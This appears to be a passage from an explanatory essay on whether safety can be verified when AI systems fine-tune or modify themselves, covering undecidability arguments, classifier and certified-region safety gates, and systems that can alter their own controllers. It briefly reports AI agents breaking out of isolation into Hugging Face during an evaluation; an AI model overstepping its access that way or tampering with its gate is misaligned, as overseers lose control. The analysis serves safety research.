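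Random changes to the weights are a poor test of whether a model stays safe under fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work that mapped a "safety basin" around a model's weights. Random changes within the basin left the model safe, while fine-tuning moved the weights out of it. This is partly because, in a model with a million weights, a random change has to be about 1,000 times as large as a targeted one to move equally far in a given direction.

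A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A model that never saw the material has no hidden skill to uncover, so an outsider must find the material and train the model on it. This should raise k, perhaps by a lot, but k stays finite. The model may also use the material if somebody puts it in the prompt, so filtering lowers I only to the extent that the model cannot make up for the gap by looking things up.

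### Can an algorithm decide whether safety survives a change?

Some AI systems already change their own prompts, tools or code, and future ones might retrain themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system will still be safe after its next change. His argument runs as follows:

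1. Safety is a property of the function that a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Some functions have the property and others lack it. A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe.
2. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to every such property: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its function has the property.
3. Self-modification is an operator Φ that turns any program into its next version. Φ always finishes, and the function of the next version depends only on the function of the present one.
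4. Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and it leaves the silent program unsafe.
5. "Φ leaves the safety verdict unchanged" is then itself a property that some functions have and others lack.
6. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this property for every program.

Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever finishes. Given a program M and an input w, one can write a new program that runs M on w and then behaves like some safe program. If M finishes, the new program is safe, and otherwise it runs forever without output and is unsafe. An algorithm that could always decide whether a program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

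The first premise is a poor fit for a capability bound, because a silent program is below the bound. This is easy to repair, since Step 6 needs only one function whose verdict Φ preserves and another whose verdict Φ changes.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the present version is known to be safe. This does not follow for every Φ that meets his premises, and his own example is an exception. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ keeps the answer to input 0 but deletes all the others. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm can always correctly predict that the next version of a program known to be safe will be unsafe. However, no algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe.

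The stronger conclusion is true for other operators. Suppose a program is safe if it responds to a shutdown command, and the next version responds to that command with whatever the current version returns for a diagnostic test. The current version may respond to the command but run forever on the test. Predicting whether the next version will respond therefore requires deciding whether the current version finishes the test, which is the halting problem again.

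Ordinary training violates the third premise because the next function depends on the weights as well as on the present function. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might multiply its input by a · b. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then compute the same function. But with the same loss and learning rate, a gradient step that takes the product from 1 to 0.81 at the first setting takes it from 1 to about −9 at the second. The proof as it stands therefore does not cover gradient training.

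The argument also covers all inputs, with no time limit. A score on a fixed test with a time limit is always decidable, because anyone can run the test. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide the question for a single finite system, but he shows that the search can be impractically long and that no single algorithm can decide the question for all finite systems. A developer with one known data centre faces only the first difficulty, but it is still serious because no computer could try every prompt of a few thousand tokens.

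### A certifier that is allowed to refuse

Although no algorithm can give the right answer for every program, a certifier can still accept a change only when it has a proof of safety and refuse all others. Such a certifier is sound, since everything it accepts is safe, but incomplete, since it also refuses some safe changes. In the shutdown example, it could accept only programs whose diagnostic test contains no loops or recursive calls, because such tests always finish. It would then refuse many programs whose tests contain loops but still finish.

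Gumbau Mezquita comes close to this reply when he discusses verifiers that reject correct behaviour. He concludes that they give no ground for trust, because they either certify nothing or reject a safe system. But rejecting a safe change reduces usefulness, not safety. His result also covers only verifiers that check a system's behaviour on a finite list of inputs, where he proves that a system can pass every test and still misbehave on other inputs. A certifier that analyses the program or the weights can in principle avoid this limitation. An interval calculation, for instance, covers infinitely many settings at once.

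He also accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system if Φ is restricted to a small set of permitted changes, though this also prevents some self-improvement. A certifier that refuses unproved changes restricts Φ in this way.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an old theoretical design, works in a similar way. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems have replaced such proofs with statistical checks. For capability control, the proof would have to show that the change keeps I at or below Ī, not that it is beneficial.

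Refusing a change is a safe default only if the present system stays below the bound without it. Refusal also stops almost all progress if the certifier can prove almost nothing, so in practice it matters how many safe changes a gate can let through.

### Gates that classify and gates that prove

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that accepts or rejects a long series of changes. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate. He requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is limited, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never ends.

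He proves that a classifier cannot deliver both if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1. The classifier sees a summary of each change. If safe and unsafe changes can produce the same summaries, then any set of summaries that rarely contains unsafe changes must also contain few safe ones:

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is below 1. When the δₙ shrink this fast, the right-hand sides have a finite sum too for a suitable β, so the gate eventually accepts almost nothing.

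The limit is also severe over finite periods. Suppose the summaries of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ sum to at most 1. The best possible classifier then accepts on average about 9 of 100 safe changes, 33 of 10,000 and 87 of a million.

The theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same over time, or at least do not drift too far apart, and that the weights vary continuously. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n · ln² n), a classifier may satisfy both conditions.

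The theorem's most important assumption is overlap. A fixed set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so there is no overlap when a gate takes all the weights as input. Overlap arises when the gate receives only a summary, such as the 13 numbers used in some of Scrivens's experiments. In Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, all 18 classifier set-ups failed on a small robot controller with 240 weights, including several that took every weight as input. One made no errors on its training data but still accepted dozens of unsafe changes. The theorem does not explain why the classifiers that used every weight failed, but their failure is good evidence that the boundary between safe and unsafe weights is hard to learn.

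His alternative is the simplest certified region, a ball around weights that someone has already verified. Let m be the distance between the system's behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour, and let L be the most that behaviour can change per unit of distance in weight space. Every setting within the radius

r = m/L

is then safe, and the gate only has to measure a distance. This gate also accepts or rejects, like a classifier. It escapes the theorem because somebody has proved that the region it accepts contains no unsafe weights.

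For the robot controller, m was 0.326 and the estimate of L was 44.57, so r was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes, and none was unsafe. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. The gate accepted no changes at the classifiers' scale, where a typical change has a length of 0.155, because the proof covers only very small changes.

To change the system further, the developer verifies it again near the edge of the ball and draws a new ball. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to avoid obstacles while it improved. Over ten balls, m fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005. In capability control, if m is the headroom below Ī, the balls would likewise shrink as capability approaches the bound. In one of five runs with the arm, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes out of 400. A correct radius would have excluded those 6.

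Scrivens has proved values of L for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, where the radius was only 0.00003. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, he estimated L from trial changes and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety factor. With a safety check of ten prompts, fine-tuning stayed inside the balls for 158 of 200 steps, and the model passed the check all 42 times it left one. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and ended in a state that counted as unsafe.

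That final state had a safety score of 0.98, but the radius formula in the first run used a margin of 1.0. If a model with a score of 1.0 is safe and one with 0.98 is not, the real margin is at most 0.02, and the radius should have been at least 50 times smaller. The distance check works as designed, but any error in m or L carries over into it.

### When the controller is part of the system

All these guarantees assume that the system cannot alter the gate. In the equations, the policy that sets u is not part of the state x. But an AI system that helps to write the evaluation code, run the training jobs or maintain the servers can affect the reading, the throttle or the certifier. The controller then belongs in x, and a proof that leaves it out does not apply to the actual system.

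Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by what they change: prompts, stored memories and skills, weights, or the surrounding code. A certified region of weights covers only changes to the weights, so a system can stay inside it and still rewrite the code that gives it tools. Most of these systems depend on benchmarks and evaluation criteria that people designed, which keeps part of the controller outside the system. But in one that they describe, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve together with the agents. The scale on which I is measured could then change along with the system, so a constant reading would no longer mean constant capability.

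One proposed remedy is to have AI systems supervise each other. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, while one that is strong enough is itself a general AI and needs its own supervisor. His proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a proof checker need not. The developer, or even the system being controlled, can supply the proof, and the checker only has to verify each step. A short program can do this without matching the system's abilities, and engineers can leave it unchanged for years.

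A fixed checker ends the regress but must be protected with locks, access rights and isolated computers, none of which the growth equation describes. Such isolation has already failed, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

A developer could treat controller failure as a disturbance and keep enough headroom to respond in time. In the running model, if something opens the throttle fully when capability is at 150, it reaches 160 in about 20 days, or about ten days if it starts at 155. The developer would have to detect the failure and stop growth within that time, using instruments and switches that the same failure has not disabled.
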